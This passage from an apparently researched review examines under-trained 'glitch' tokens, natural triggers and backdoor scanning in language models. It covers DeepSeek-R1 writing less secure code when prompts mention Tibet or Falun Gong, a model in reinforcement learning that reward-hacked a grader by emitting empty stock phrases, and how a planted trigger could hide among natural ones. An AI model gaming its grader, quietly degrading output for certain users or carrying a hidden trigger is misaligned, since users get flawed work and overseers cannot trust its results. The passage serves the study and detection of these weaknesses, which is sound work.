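*E<sub>i</sub>* is the token's output embedding. The distance is 0 if both vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. In an invented two-dimensional example, two reserved tokens at (1.0, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.4) give a reference vector of (0.9, 0.3). "Zorbfan", at (1.8, 0.6), points in the same direction, so its distance is 0. "Cat", at (−0.3, 0.9), has a distance of 1. The indicator works because training pushes the output embeddings in a similar direction for all tokens that never come next.

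Land and Bartolo could check the indicators against real token counts for OLMo v1.7 because its developers publish their training data. The indicators tracked how often a token occurred in training, across ten orders of magnitude. When they ran the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens, 191 failed, and testing only the top 2% had already found 175 of these. The 1% threshold is strict, and they note that some tokens that pass the test still cause errors.

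### How many there are

Land and Bartolo found under-trained tokens in every model they tested, usually between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. The table gives a selection, with percentages calculated from their counts.

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed tokens | Share | Origin of the tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% | Built on the model's own training data |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 | 0.35% | Taken from GPT-NeoX |
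| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% | Built for GPT-2 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% | Taken from GPT-2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 | 0.06% | Small vocabulary |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% | Extended from an OpenAI tokenizer |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.62% | Extended from the same OpenAI tokenizer |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 | 0.31% | Large multilingual vocabulary |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.23% | Same as Gemma 7B |

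The first four rows are the best evidence that a mismatch between tokenizer and training text produces under-trained tokens. GPT-NeoX and OLMo use nearly the same vocabulary, but only GPT-NeoX was trained on the text used to build the tokenizer, and OLMo has almost 18 times as many under-trained tokens. GPT-J, which reuses GPT-2's tokenizer, also has more of them than GPT-2. The test confirms " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-J and in Microsoft's Phi-2, which also uses the GPT-2 tokenizer, but not in GPT-2 itself.

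Mismatch does not fully explain the number of under-trained tokens, since Gemma 2B has four times as many confirmed ones as Gemma 7B with the same vocabulary. The counts for the worst models are probably too low. For Qwen1.5 32B, 83% of the candidates failed the test, so there were presumably more under-trained tokens below the 2% cut-off.

A string can enter the vocabulary without being common across the whole corpus. Land and Bartolo were able to trace individual tokens in StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, because its developers published the tokenizer's training data. Several very long tokens came from a single document that demonstrated the maximum length of variable names in Java. Others came from a file listing solutions to a word game.

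### GlitchMiner's search by uncertainty

Land and Bartolo's indicators depend on how a developer set up the embeddings and weight decay. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, tried to avoid this by searching for tokens that make the model uncertain. They ask the model to repeat a token and measure the entropy of its prediction at the point where the token should appear:

$$H(t) = -\sum_{v \in V} P(v \mid h(t)) \log P(v \mid h(t))$$

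*V* is the vocabulary and *P*(*v* | *h*(*t*)) is the probability that the model gives to *v* as the next token when the prompt contains *t*. The entropy is about 0.10 if the model gives 98% to one token and 2% to another, and about 1.39 if it gives 25% to each of four tokens.

GlitchMiner avoids running the model on the whole vocabulary by using the gradient to estimate the entropy of other tokens, with the same kind of linear approximation that Wallace and colleagues used to find adversarial triggers. The approximation is poor over long distances, so the search considers only the 32 tokens nearest to the current one. It runs the model on the eight with the highest estimates and continues from the one with the highest actual entropy. A token counts as a glitch token if the model fails to repeat it in all three of the prompt formats that Wu and colleagues use.

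On ten models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, an average of 612 of GlitchMiner's first 1,000 guesses and 980 of its first 2,000 were glitch tokens, about a tenth more than the best existing methods found. This is a modest gain over Land and Bartolo's test, one of the two methods in the comparison. The counts are also weak evidence of how common severe cases are, because Wu and colleagues define glitch tokens more loosely than Land and Bartolo do. A token to which the model gives a 30% probability can fail Wu and colleagues' test if another token is more probable, but would easily pass Land and Bartolo's.

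Entropy is useful for finding tokens that confuse a model, but much less so for finding tokens that the model consistently misreads as something else. If a model reads a token as "distribute" with high confidence, its entropy is low, so GlitchMiner would rank that token below one that produces uncertain predictions.

### DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss and what the tokens reveal

Later vocabularies also contain such tokens. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (January 2025) reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked to repeat each of 70,698 tokens twice. These were the tokens left in its vocabulary of 128,000 after removing entries with nonstandard characters, including nearly all Chinese text. Many of the tokens it failed to repeat were fragments of longer strings, but some were whole words. DeepSeek-V3 read " Nameeee" as emoji, rare symbols or acronyms. It replaced "everydaycalculation" with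 the names of other tools for teaching mathematics, which suggests that it had learned roughly what context the string appears in but not the string itself.

Around a hundred of the failures were non-English words, mostly from Cebuano and other regional languages of the Philippines. The model associated "kasarangang", Cebuano for "moderate", with temperature and sometimes replaced it with "°C". The investigator attributes this to the word's frequent use in descriptions of climates on the Cebuano Wikipedia. The post lists failures but doesn't give a total.

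OpenAI's closed models are harder to examine, but OpenAI has used the same tokenizer since GPT-4o, including for its open-weight model gpt-oss. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025) therefore measured the embeddings of gpt-oss to find candidate under-trained tokens for GPT-5. About 936 of some 200,000 tokens had very short embeddings, but most of these are reserved entries or bytes that ordinary text does not contain. Some tokens did cause failures. For example, when asked to repeat a word in Cyrillic script, the model returned a Malayalam word that apparently means "people".

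These tokens reveal information about the data used to train both the tokenizer and the model. A token's presence in the vocabulary shows that the string was frequent in the tokenizer's training text. GPT-4o's vocabulary, for example, includes tokens that Land and Bartolo trace to Chinese advertisements, one of them for a lottery app. Whether the model handles the token correctly shows whether the string also occurred in the model's own training text. A model that can translate an obscure advertising slogan stored as a single token must have been trained on text containing that slogan.

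In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) breaks the output matrices of gpt-oss-120B and two smaller models into their main directions and lists the tokens that each direction favours. Miyashita reads these groups of tokens as evidence of what went into the training data and how the developers curated it. The method does not require querying the model, but someone has to interpret the groups.

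Glitch tokens can also identify a model's ancestry. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* matched instruction-following GPT-3 models to the base models they were built from, using correlations in how they responded to these tokens. Land and Bartolo found that Mistral's "medium" model, which was available to them only through the company's API, failed on tokens typical of Llama 2. This supported a suspicion that Mistral had built it from Llama 2.

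The evidence does not show that the problem has gone away. Developers have fixed individual cases. ChatGPT stopped misreading the original tokens in February 2023, and none of the candidates that Land and Bartolo took from Claude 2's tokenizer worked on Claude 3. But new vocabularies are several times larger and cover more languages, which brings in new rare strings. The more recent failures are mostly wrong words and repetition, which are less dramatic than GPT-3's insults, though researchers used different models and prompts. The studies of DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss did not apply Land and Bartolo's 1% test, so we cannot tell from them whether the share of under-trained tokens has fallen since 2024.

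### Erratic output and chosen behaviour

Unlike a planted trigger, an under-trained token usually produces a mixture of evasions, wrong words and occasionally correct answers. In Rumbelow and Watkins's tests, " Dragonbound" led GPT-3 to answer "Deity" to all twelve wordings of the prompt, but only one other token was this consistent. For most of the tokens, the attack success rate for any single output would be low. Nearly all the prompts asked the model to repeat the token, so the results show little about how such a token affects an unrelated task, such as classifying a review.

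GlitchMiner and trigger inversion have nearly opposite objectives. GlitchMiner searches for tokens that spread the model's prediction over many outputs, while trigger inversion searches for a pattern that concentrates it on one.

The cases most like a backdoor involve control tokens, which mark where a text or a stage of the model's work ends. Land and Bartolo found a Chinese character that appears to make GPT-4o end its text. DeepSeek's reasoning model r1 sometimes treated " Nameeee" as the marker that ends its reasoning, which cut the reasoning short and left the model's output confused. A word that reliably cuts off a model's answers would be useful to an attacker, and someone who found one in a downloaded model could not tell from the effect alone whether someone had planted it.

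If a fine-tuned model and its public base model both mishandle the token in the same way, the supplier who did the fine-tuning is probably not to blame, though the base model could still contain a backdoor.

### Effects on backdoor scans

Some indirect evidence suggests that searches for triggers run into under-trained tokens. Several of those that Land and Bartolo found in Llama 2 had already appeared in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024), in which Geiping and colleagues looked for strings that steer a model's output. Scanners that invert triggers use a similar search, so they could return these tokens too. Sweeps that try thousands of vocabulary tokens one by one, such as ToxScreen's, will include some unless the evaluators filter them out.

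The geometry of the embeddings suggests that the effect varies between models. In a gradient search, tokens whose embeddings lie far from the average tend to get extreme estimates, good or bad. The odd tokens in GPT-2 XL lie farthest from the average, so they should appear among the top candidates unusually often. In a model where their embeddings have all shrunk to almost zero, they get nearly identical estimates, which give the search little basis for preferring one of them. In both cases the search still tests its candidates by running the model, and a token with erratic effects would often fail this test because it doesn't push every input towards the same output.

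Neither Land and Bartolo nor Wu and colleagues ran a backdoor detector, so their counts do not measure how many false alarms under-trained tokens cause. A direct test would scan the same clean models twice, once with the full vocabulary and once without the tokens that fail Land and Bartolo's test. Leaving these tokens out of every scan would be a mistake, though. Ordinary users almost never type them, so an attacker might choose one as a trigger.

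## Ordinary words and symbols that change a released model's behaviour

Ordinary inputs, such as a mention of Tibet or a question mark, can also change what a model does. Researchers found this by using or auditing finished models, without running a trigger search. Unlike " SolidGoldMagikarp", which hardly anyone types by accident, these inputs appear in normal prompts.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

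In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with public weights. The security company CrowdStrike tested whether the model writes worse code when the prompt mentions subjects that are politically sensitive in China, and published the results in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025).

CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and combined them with a one-sentence system prompt, the instruction a model receives before the user's request. The sentence told the model that it generates code, and CrowdStrike varied the ending, with phrases such as "for a financial institution", "based in Tibet" or "run by the Falun Gong", a spiritual movement that China bans. Each model received every task five times with each of the 121 versions of the sentence, for a total of 30,250 prompts. A second language model then scored the security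 of every answer.

The endings were all unrelated to the tasks. Without them, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 8.2 percentage points, or 43%.

The report compares R1 with two unnamed open models from Western companies and with a smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. The smaller model often showed an even stronger bias. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, gives a baseline of 16% for one of the Western models. CrowdStrike gives no figures for how often the Western models wrote vulnerable code when the prompt contained the sensitive words, so its report does not establish that the effect is specific to R1.

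R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while the Western models almost always complied. Sometimes R1 called the group sensitive and planned the code in detail in its visible reasoning, then gave a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights without any external filter, so the refusals came from the model itself.

### How strong the effect is

Earlier figures from the same research make the Tibet result look weaker. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, which relays a Washington Post article, reports that R1's code for an industrial control system ordinarily had flaws 22.8% of the time. If that is the right baseline, "Tibet" added only 4.4 points, and mentioning a control system accounts for the rest of the increase.

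Each version of the sentence produced 250 answers, so if CrowdStrike scored them all, the comparison is between 57 flawed answers and 68. If the answers are independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four. CrowdStrike says mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong had statistically significant effects, but it does not name the test or mention any correction for trying 121 versions. About six versions would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if none had a real effect. But chance results would be no more likely for politically sensitive subjects, so there is probably a real effect, smaller and less certain than the headline figure suggests.

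The result for the militant group Islamic State is much firmer. Tom's Hardware reports a flaw rate of 42.1%, too far above 22.8% to be chance, even though R1 refused 61% of these requests. But Islamic State is not a specifically Chinese taboo. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* notes that Western models also refuse terrorism-related requests.

The language model that scored the code is another source of doubt. It agreed with a human on 91% of 85 answers, which is good enough if its mistakes are equally common with and without the sensitive words. But 85 answers are too few to check this, and words such as "Uyghurs" in the generated code could affect the model's scores.

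Code security may also depend on many harmless details of the prompt. *When AI Takes the Wheel* (2025), a study of AI-written browser extensions, cites earlier findings that small changes in a prompt can significantly affect the code's safety. An effect of a few points for "Tibet" would be less remarkable if "Portugal", say, had a similar effect.

Even at face value, the effect on code is weak compared with that of a planted trigger, which can change the output for nearly every input. With "Tibet" in the prompt, R1 still wrote acceptable code nearly three times out of four. A policy brief from FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, describes the decline as dramatic, which fits the result for Islamic State but not the one for Tibet. A scanner that looks for a string forcing one particular output would almost certainly miss a shift of eight percentage points. CrowdStrike found the shift because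 it had guessed which subjects to try.

### Side effect, association or sabotage

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause. Its preferred explanation is that DeepSeek may have trained R1 to follow Chinese law, which requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". R1 may have learned from this training to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, which could have affected its behaviour in general, including the quality of its code.

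This would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject changes a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. In the best-known experiments, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave hostile or dangerous answers to ordinary questions. CrowdStrike suggests that training on other subjects can also affect the code a model writes, but did not test this. The explanation also fits the Islamic State result, since safety training anywhere would teach a model to associate that group with harm.

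Another possibility is that R1 saw fewer good programming examples connected with some of these subjects. The Decoder mentions this for regions such as Tibet. The explanation is much less convincing for Taiwan, which has a large software industry but also got weaker code from R1. A test would need politically harmless places that rarely appear in programming texts, but CrowdStrike's list contains none.

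The Washington Post also raised the possibility of sabotage. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained its models specifically to produce insecure code, and the small size of the effect supports this. About a fifth of R1's code was vulnerable anyway, so a saboteur would gain little from raising the rate by a few points in a model that anyone can download and test. This is not conclusive, because a saboteur who wanted to be able to deny it would choose a weak effect.

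A side effect of alignment training seems the most plausible of the three, mainly because R1's refusals show that it had learned to treat some of these groups differently. DeepSeek published the base model it developed R1 from, so researchers could check whether the gap was already there before the later training. If it was, the general training text caused it; otherwise the later training did, though the comparison would not show whether anyone intended it.

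### Booz Allen's follow-up

In May 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen tested four newer Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6 with a similar system prompt for *What's in America's Code?* (2026). It asked each model to build an administration console, once for an unspecified user and once for a US government agency. When the console was for the agency, the vulnerability score rose by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It stayed the same for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18% for Claude.

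These percentages come from a single coding task. According to the technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?*, the company repeated key tests up to 15 times and scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities because of refusals. Booz Allen also claims in the appendix that every Chinese model refused every China-related request in a set of mock government tasks while completing the Russian equivalents, but its own chart shows an average refusal rate of 8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

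The two studies do not show a pattern of Chinese models harming American users. Tom's Hardware reports that R1 wrote its most secure code for American clients, and its successor V4-Pro barely changed when the client was the US government. The 130% figure for Qwen is large enough to justify a proper replication. Booz Allen says it has no proof that the flaws are intentional, yet recommends that the US government block Chinese models by default. It also advertises its own tools for evaluating models, so it has a commercial interest here.

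### Graders that accept empty answers

Developers often use language models to grade other models' work. In one kind of reinforcement learning, the grader receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and decides whether the response matches the reference. The model being trained receives a reward for each "yes".

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and was producing stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one. The grader, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting them. Training reinforced whatever the grader accepted, so it had in effect become a search for triggers.

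Zhao and colleagues then tested ten very short inputs, including punctuation marks and stock openings in several languages. They submitted each one as the response to every question in five test sets, three of them mathematical. None of the inputs contains an answer, so a grader should reject them all. The share that a grader accepts is the attack success rate, which Zhao and colleagues call a false positive rate.

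| Grader | Average accepted (%) | Worst input and test set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a grader | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a grader with extra negative examples | 0.1 | 2.9 |

The worst cases for the two large open models are as strong as a typical planted trigger. These models also grade ordinary responses well. Qwen2.5-72B had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 with human graders, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the models grade normally except when they see a meaningless string, they look very much like backdoored graders.

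Other wordings can produce the same effect. Translations of the same opening often worked, and Zhao and colleagues compared embeddings to find a phrase similar in meaning to one of the ten. That phrase made GPT-4o accept 16.1% of responses on a set of school maths problems. The effect also varies with the questions and the model. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 0.7% of the empty responses on one general test set and 28.2% on a set of competition mathematics, where GPT-4o accepted 3.6%.

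Removing the question from the grader's prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate on the school maths problems from 87.6% to zero. On one of the general test sets, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. A grader that sees an easy question may solve it, find that its own answer matches the reference, and credit the response with that answer. Zhao and colleagues leave the mechanism open, so this is a guess.

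To remove the weakness, the researchers took 160,000 existing graded responses and added 20,000 that contained only the first sentence of a worked solution, labelled as wrong. They kept the ten test inputs out of this data, so the retrained Qwen2.5-7B's nearly complete immunity to them is evidence that it learned a general lesson rather than memorising strings. Its agreement with human graders also rose from 0.80 to 0.90.

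The extra examples account for only part of the improvement, mainly in the worst case. Another team had already reduced the average from 12.6% to 1.1% by training the same model on the original 160,000 responses. Asking the grader to reason step by step and taking a majority vote made the untrained Qwen2.5-7B worse, raising its average to 40.4%.

All these graders are now old, and the study does not show how common the problem is in current ones. It is still good evidence that the weakness was unintended, because Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic built their models separately and it is very unlikely that all four planted the same weakness. A malicious supplier could still use it to hide an attack by training a grader to accept one more empty phrase, which a buyer would have little chance of telling from the others.

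### Separators and prompt format

Prompts often contain a few solved examples before the real question, and the prompt's writer has to choose a character to separate them. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only this character, trying 30 punctuation marks and other symbols, including a line break. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

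| Model | Best separator | Worst separator | Average over 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (&) | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.0% (!) | 41.5% (#) | 49.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (@) | 33.0% (?) | 69.3% |

The gap in accuracy between the best and worst separators is 16 to 29 points for the open models and 46 for GPT-4o. These gaps exaggerate the usual effect because they compare the extremes of 30 separators; the standard deviation for the open models is about 4 to 6 points. GPT-4o's large gap is mostly due to the question mark, as the other 29 separators average about 70.6%. The question mark halves GPT-4o's accuracy, which makes it a strong and quite specific natural trigger.

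The worst character differs between models, and the choice matters more for some models than for others. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the gaps for the open models were only 2 to 10 points. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) found no notable difference between commas, semicolons and vertical bars as list separators, but its task was different and it tested only those three characters.

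Su and colleagues looked for a mechanism by having the model look up a word in a list of examples. Llama 3.1 8B's attention to the right entry was 25% higher when the examples were separated by a line break than by a space. This fits with their most useful remedy, naming the separator in the prompt, which raised Qwen2.5 7B's average on MMLU by 14.2 points. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on data with varied separators did not help, perhaps because the data contained no prompts with solved examples.

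Some of what researchers call format sensitivity comes from faulty scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reworded the instructions and answer formats of standard tests in 12 ways. With the usual automatic scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90%. When a language model judged whether each answer was correct, the standard deviation of its accuracy fell from 28 points to 0.5. The automatic scoring had rejected right answers because of how the models expressed them.

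*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) reports that when the prompt asked Microsoft's Phi-4 to answer in JSON, a format for structured data, 85.3% of its answers began with a code-block marker. The scoring program could read only 2.8% of the answers, and accuracy was 0.7%. Qwen2.5-72B was almost unaffected by format.

Hua and colleagues varied different things from Su and colleagues, so their result does not refute the one about separators, though scoring may explain part of it. They used a model as judge, which the findings about graders suggest can be risky, but they checked it against human annotators. Some sensitivity remains in the annotators' verdicts. For 27% of the questions, at least one of the 12 wordings changed whether the answer was correct. These changes largely cancel out in an average, but they matter to anyone checking whether a particular phrase changes a particular answer. *Prompt-agnostic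 Language Models* (2026), which reviews this research, still describes the problem as well documented and notes that it does not disappear in larger models.

There is little reason to suspect that these separators are planted triggers. They make wrong answers more common without favouring any particular answer, and the harmful character differs between developers' models. An attacker would have no obvious use for them except to lower a rival's benchmark scores.

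### Unknown intent in released models

The argument that relies on comparing models from several independent developers works for graders and separators but not for R1, because CrowdStrike did not publish the necessary comparison. Outsiders also can't search R1's training data for the cause, as they can search SNLI for the word "nobody", because DeepSeek has not released the data. DeepSeek had not answered the Washington Post's questions when Tom's Hardware reported on them, and the developers of the four models that Booz Allen tested did not respond to Fox News, though a denial would have proved little.

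Part of R1's behaviour was probably intended. If DeepSeek trained the model to refuse requests connected with Falun Gong, these refusals literally meet the definition of a backdoor. So would those of any model that its developer trained to refuse requests for help with explosives. People don't normally call refusals about explosives backdoors, because they expect them and because the refusals depend on the meaning of the request, not its exact wording. R1's refusals are harder to classify, because users outside China may not expect them from a coding assistant.

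Users have no reason to notice the weaker code, unlike a refusal. The same mention of Falun Gong can produce either a refusal that the developer wanted or insecure code that it may not have known about. Whatever the developer intended, CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding model in the setting where they will use it, because generic benchmarks would not contain the relevant words.

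## Scans of normally trained models for natural backdoors

Someone has to think of testing "Tibet" or a question mark to discover that it affects a model. Trigger inversion uses an optimiser to search for triggers, so it can also find ones that nobody would have guessed. Two research groups have run it on normally trained models, one mostly on image models and the other on code models. Both report natural triggers throughout, though many of those in the code models are weak.

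### How trigger inversion reaches a verdict

Wallace and colleagues searched for a trigger that forces one chosen label. Trigger inversion repeats this search for every label the model can give, because the person scanning the model doesn't know which one an attacker would have chosen. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, write the quantity to minimise as

$$\mathcal{L}_{inv}(t_y, y) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}'}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(x \oplus t_y), y)\right]$$

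Here *y* is the label under suspicion, 𝒟′ is a small set of clean inputs, and ⊕ adds the candidate trigger *t<sub>y</sub>* to an input *x*. The symbols ℒ and *f* again stand for the loss and the model. A scan has three steps:

1. For one label, search for the trigger with the smallest average loss.
2. Do the same for every other label.
3. Compare the smallest losses. If one label's loss is far below all the others, call the model backdoored and report that label and its trigger.

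The third step assumes that poisoning makes the attacker's label much easier to reach than the rest. (The rule as Chen and colleagues print it compares the losses of a single trigger on different labels. Almost any successful trigger would satisfy that, and their explanation makes clear that they mean the comparison in step 3.)

Suppose a classifier sorts news articles into four sections. The scanner flags the classifier if the lowest of its four losses is less than a quarter of the second lowest. The table gives invented results for three clean classifiers.

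| Target label | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1.31 | 1.26 | 0.11 |
| Sport | 1.08 | 1.14 | 0.08 |
| Business | 1.20 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Technology | 1.15 | 1.10 | 0.12 |

Classifier A passes. Its easiest label to reach is "sport", but a loss of 1.08 means the best trigger typically gives "sport" a probability of only about 34%. "Technology" is almost as easy to reach.

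Most of the business articles in classifier B's training data came from one news agency, which signs every article "Harlow". It learned this spurious feature, so when "Harlow" is added to an article about football, the classifier assigns "business" a probability of about 91%. The loss of 0.09 is far below a quarter of 1.10, so the scanner raises a false alarm.

Classifier C has the same problem in all four sections, because each section's articles came from a different agency with its own signature. It is the easiest of the three to manipulate, yet it passes the scan because no label stands out. If an attacker then planted a trigger for "sport" and the loss for that label fell to 0.04, the model would still pass, since 0.04 is more than a quarter of 0.09. With this rule, natural triggers can hide a planted one as well as cause false alarms.

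A scanner can avoid this by flagging any short trigger that works on most inputs, regardless of the other labels. This rule would catch the planted trigger in C, but would also flag B and C when they are clean. The choice of rule matters most for two-label classifiers, such as sentiment classifiers, because there is only one other label for comparison.

### Tao and colleagues' 56 downloaded models

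Tao and colleagues, who found the "tomatoes" trigger, scanned 56 downloaded models in 2022. Forty classify images, 14 process language and two analyse compiled programs. They define a backdoor vulnerability by four conditions:

- The model is accurate on ordinary inputs.
- Adding the trigger makes it give the label the attacker wants.
- The same trigger works on most inputs.
- A person would still classify the altered input as before.

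The definition doesn't depend on how the trigger arose, so both planted and natural triggers can meet it. Tao and colleagues call the vulnerability natural if the training data and procedure were clean.

Nobody can put human judgement into an optimiser, so the searches replace the fourth condition with a limit on how much the trigger changes the input. In the image searches, a natural trigger counted only if it was no larger than the planted trigger of the same type. For text, the change is measured by the number of added words. Word count is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes, since one "not" can reverse a sentence and ten added words can outweigh a one-sentence film review.

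The limit is also generous for some image triggers. One type of attack covers half of the picture with part of another, and its natural counterpart succeeded on 99.95% of images on average, which Tao and colleagues don't find surprising. Small patches are a better test. One patch covering 0.9% of the picture made a model from the official PyTorch site give the target label for 93.82% of 50,000 test images. The planted patch they show for comparison covers 4.6%. A scanner that treats small triggers as suspicious would therefore rate the natural patch as more suspicious. The comparison is slightly unfair, though, because the attacker chose the planted patch's size and didn't need to minimize it.

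### What the 315 natural backdoors include

Tao and colleagues report 315 natural backdoors. Three existing scanners found 24, 53 and 65 when run on the downloaded models. The total of 315 depends on how many trigger types and target labels they tried, so it isn't a rate.

The total of 315 probably doesn't include the language models either. The three scanners are for images, and Tao and colleagues say that the 315 cover "all the four classes", which are their categories of image trigger. *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), the conference version, leaves out the two models for compiled programs, and its total is still 315.

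Tao and colleagues take the existing scanners' low counts as a sign that the scanners miss most vulnerabilities. But a buyer who only wants to know whether someone tampered with a model would want a scanner to find few triggers in clean models. The counts don't give a false alarm rate, because neither version of the study reports how many of the clean models the three scanners would have called backdoored. Tao and colleagues cite an earlier study, Ex-Ray, for the finding that natural backdoors lead to many false positives.

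### The 14 language models

The language models were five sentiment classifiers for IMDB film reviews, five for Rotten Tomatoes reviews and four that sort news into four topics. Tao and colleagues scanned them with two existing tools for text, PICCOLO and DBS. Both tools represent each trigger word as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, so they can search gradually instead of jumping between tokens. They use gradients to adjust the weights until almost all of the weight lies on one word.

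The tools needed only 40 to 80 sample texts to find a trigger, which Tao and colleagues then tried on the whole test set. For all 14 models, they found triggers of at most ten words that succeeded on more than 80% of texts. A one-word trigger succeeded on 84.78% of texts for an IMDB classifier, and four-word triggers succeeded on more than 94% for three Rotten Tomatoes classifiers. On the news classifiers, PICCOLO's triggers had two to six words and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

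For text, existing scanners had no difficulty finding natural triggers, and the contrast between 315 and 65 does not apply. How many of the 14 models a scan would flag depends on its rule. A scan that flagged every trigger of up to ten words that succeeds on more than 80% of texts would flag all of them. A rule that compares labels might pass many, because Tao and colleagues chose the target label at random, so the other labels are probably easy to reach too, as in classifier C. This is a guess, since they tried only one target per dataset.

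### Causes: data, architecture and training

Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data. Their experiments on the causes all used image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes.

Tao and colleagues first searched for triggers that work on three models at once, then tried them on five others with different architectures trained on the same pictures. Most succeeded more than 70% of the time, and the weakest changed about half of the predictions. Random guessing would produce the target label 10% of the time. For the 2024 version, they also trained three models on random 80% samples of the data. Triggers found on one model succeeded on the other two between 80.9% and 96.3% of the time, and all of these triggers were mostly blue pixels. These results are weaker evidence than they look, because any two of the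 samples share most of their pictures.

Natural triggers may not all have the same cause. Triggers found on ResNet-50, a conventional image network, rarely worked on a vision transformer, a newer design that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, even though both models had learned from the same pictures. One trigger found on the transformer succeeded 80.4% of the time there and 72.4% of the time on ResNet-50. It resembled the target class and may well come from the data. The ResNet-50 trigger looked like random pixels and seems to depend on the particular model.

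The training procedure mattered less. When Tao and colleagues retrained one model with different settings, a smaller batch size lowered the triggers' success rate by about 20 percentage points, and changing the optimiser noticeably affected one type of trigger. The triggers still worked on about half of the pictures or more.

### Chen and colleagues' code models

Chen and colleagues looked for natural triggers in models that work with program code. They fine-tuned CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder on four tasks:

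- Defect detection: decide whether a C function contains a vulnerability.
- Code search: rank pieces of Python code by how well they match a query.
- Code summarisation: describe a Python function in words.
- Code repair: correct a faulty Java function.

They also scanned StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, as downloaded, but only on summarisation. With several targets per task, this makes 44 scenarios across five models. They used a sixth model, GPT-3.5, only to test transfer. All six models are old, and the two downloaded models have only about a billion parameters each.

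The scanner, EliBadCode, changes only the names of variables and functions, so the program still does the same thing. It uses gradients to search for triggers among tokens that can form such names. The trigger is meant to reverse the verdict in defect detection, replace a word in the summary with its opposite in summarisation (such as "open" with "close"), and replace a symbol in the repaired code with its opposite in repair (such as "==" with "!="). The table gives the average attack success rate in per cent for the three fine-tuned models.

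| Task | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, natural triggers | 37.7 | 6.4 | 68.1 |
| Defect detection, planted triggers | nearly 100 | nearly 100 | nearly 100 |
| Summarisation, natural triggers | 5.8 | 13.3 | 3.6 |
| Repair, natural triggers | 5.9 | 3.1 | 2.3 |

StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder had average success rates of 5.4% and 7.1%. Code search has no success rate, so Chen and colleagues measured where the altered code ranked in the results. On average, it was 27% to 28% of the way down the list, compared with about 49% after they removed the triggers' effect.

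Chen and colleagues conclude that natural backdoors are prevalent in code models. Their figures support this only if very weak triggers count as backdoors. Outside code search, natural triggers succeeded less than 10% of the time in 30 of 38 scenarios and more than half the time in only three, all in defect detection. A scanner looking for a trigger that works on most inputs would have missed nearly all of them.

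The three strong results need a caveat because the defect detectors were right only 60% to 66% of the time when choosing between two answers, which is not much better than guessing. Such a model presumably makes many borderline predictions, which a new variable name can change in either direction. It would also fail Tao and colleagues' first condition, that the model must be accurate.

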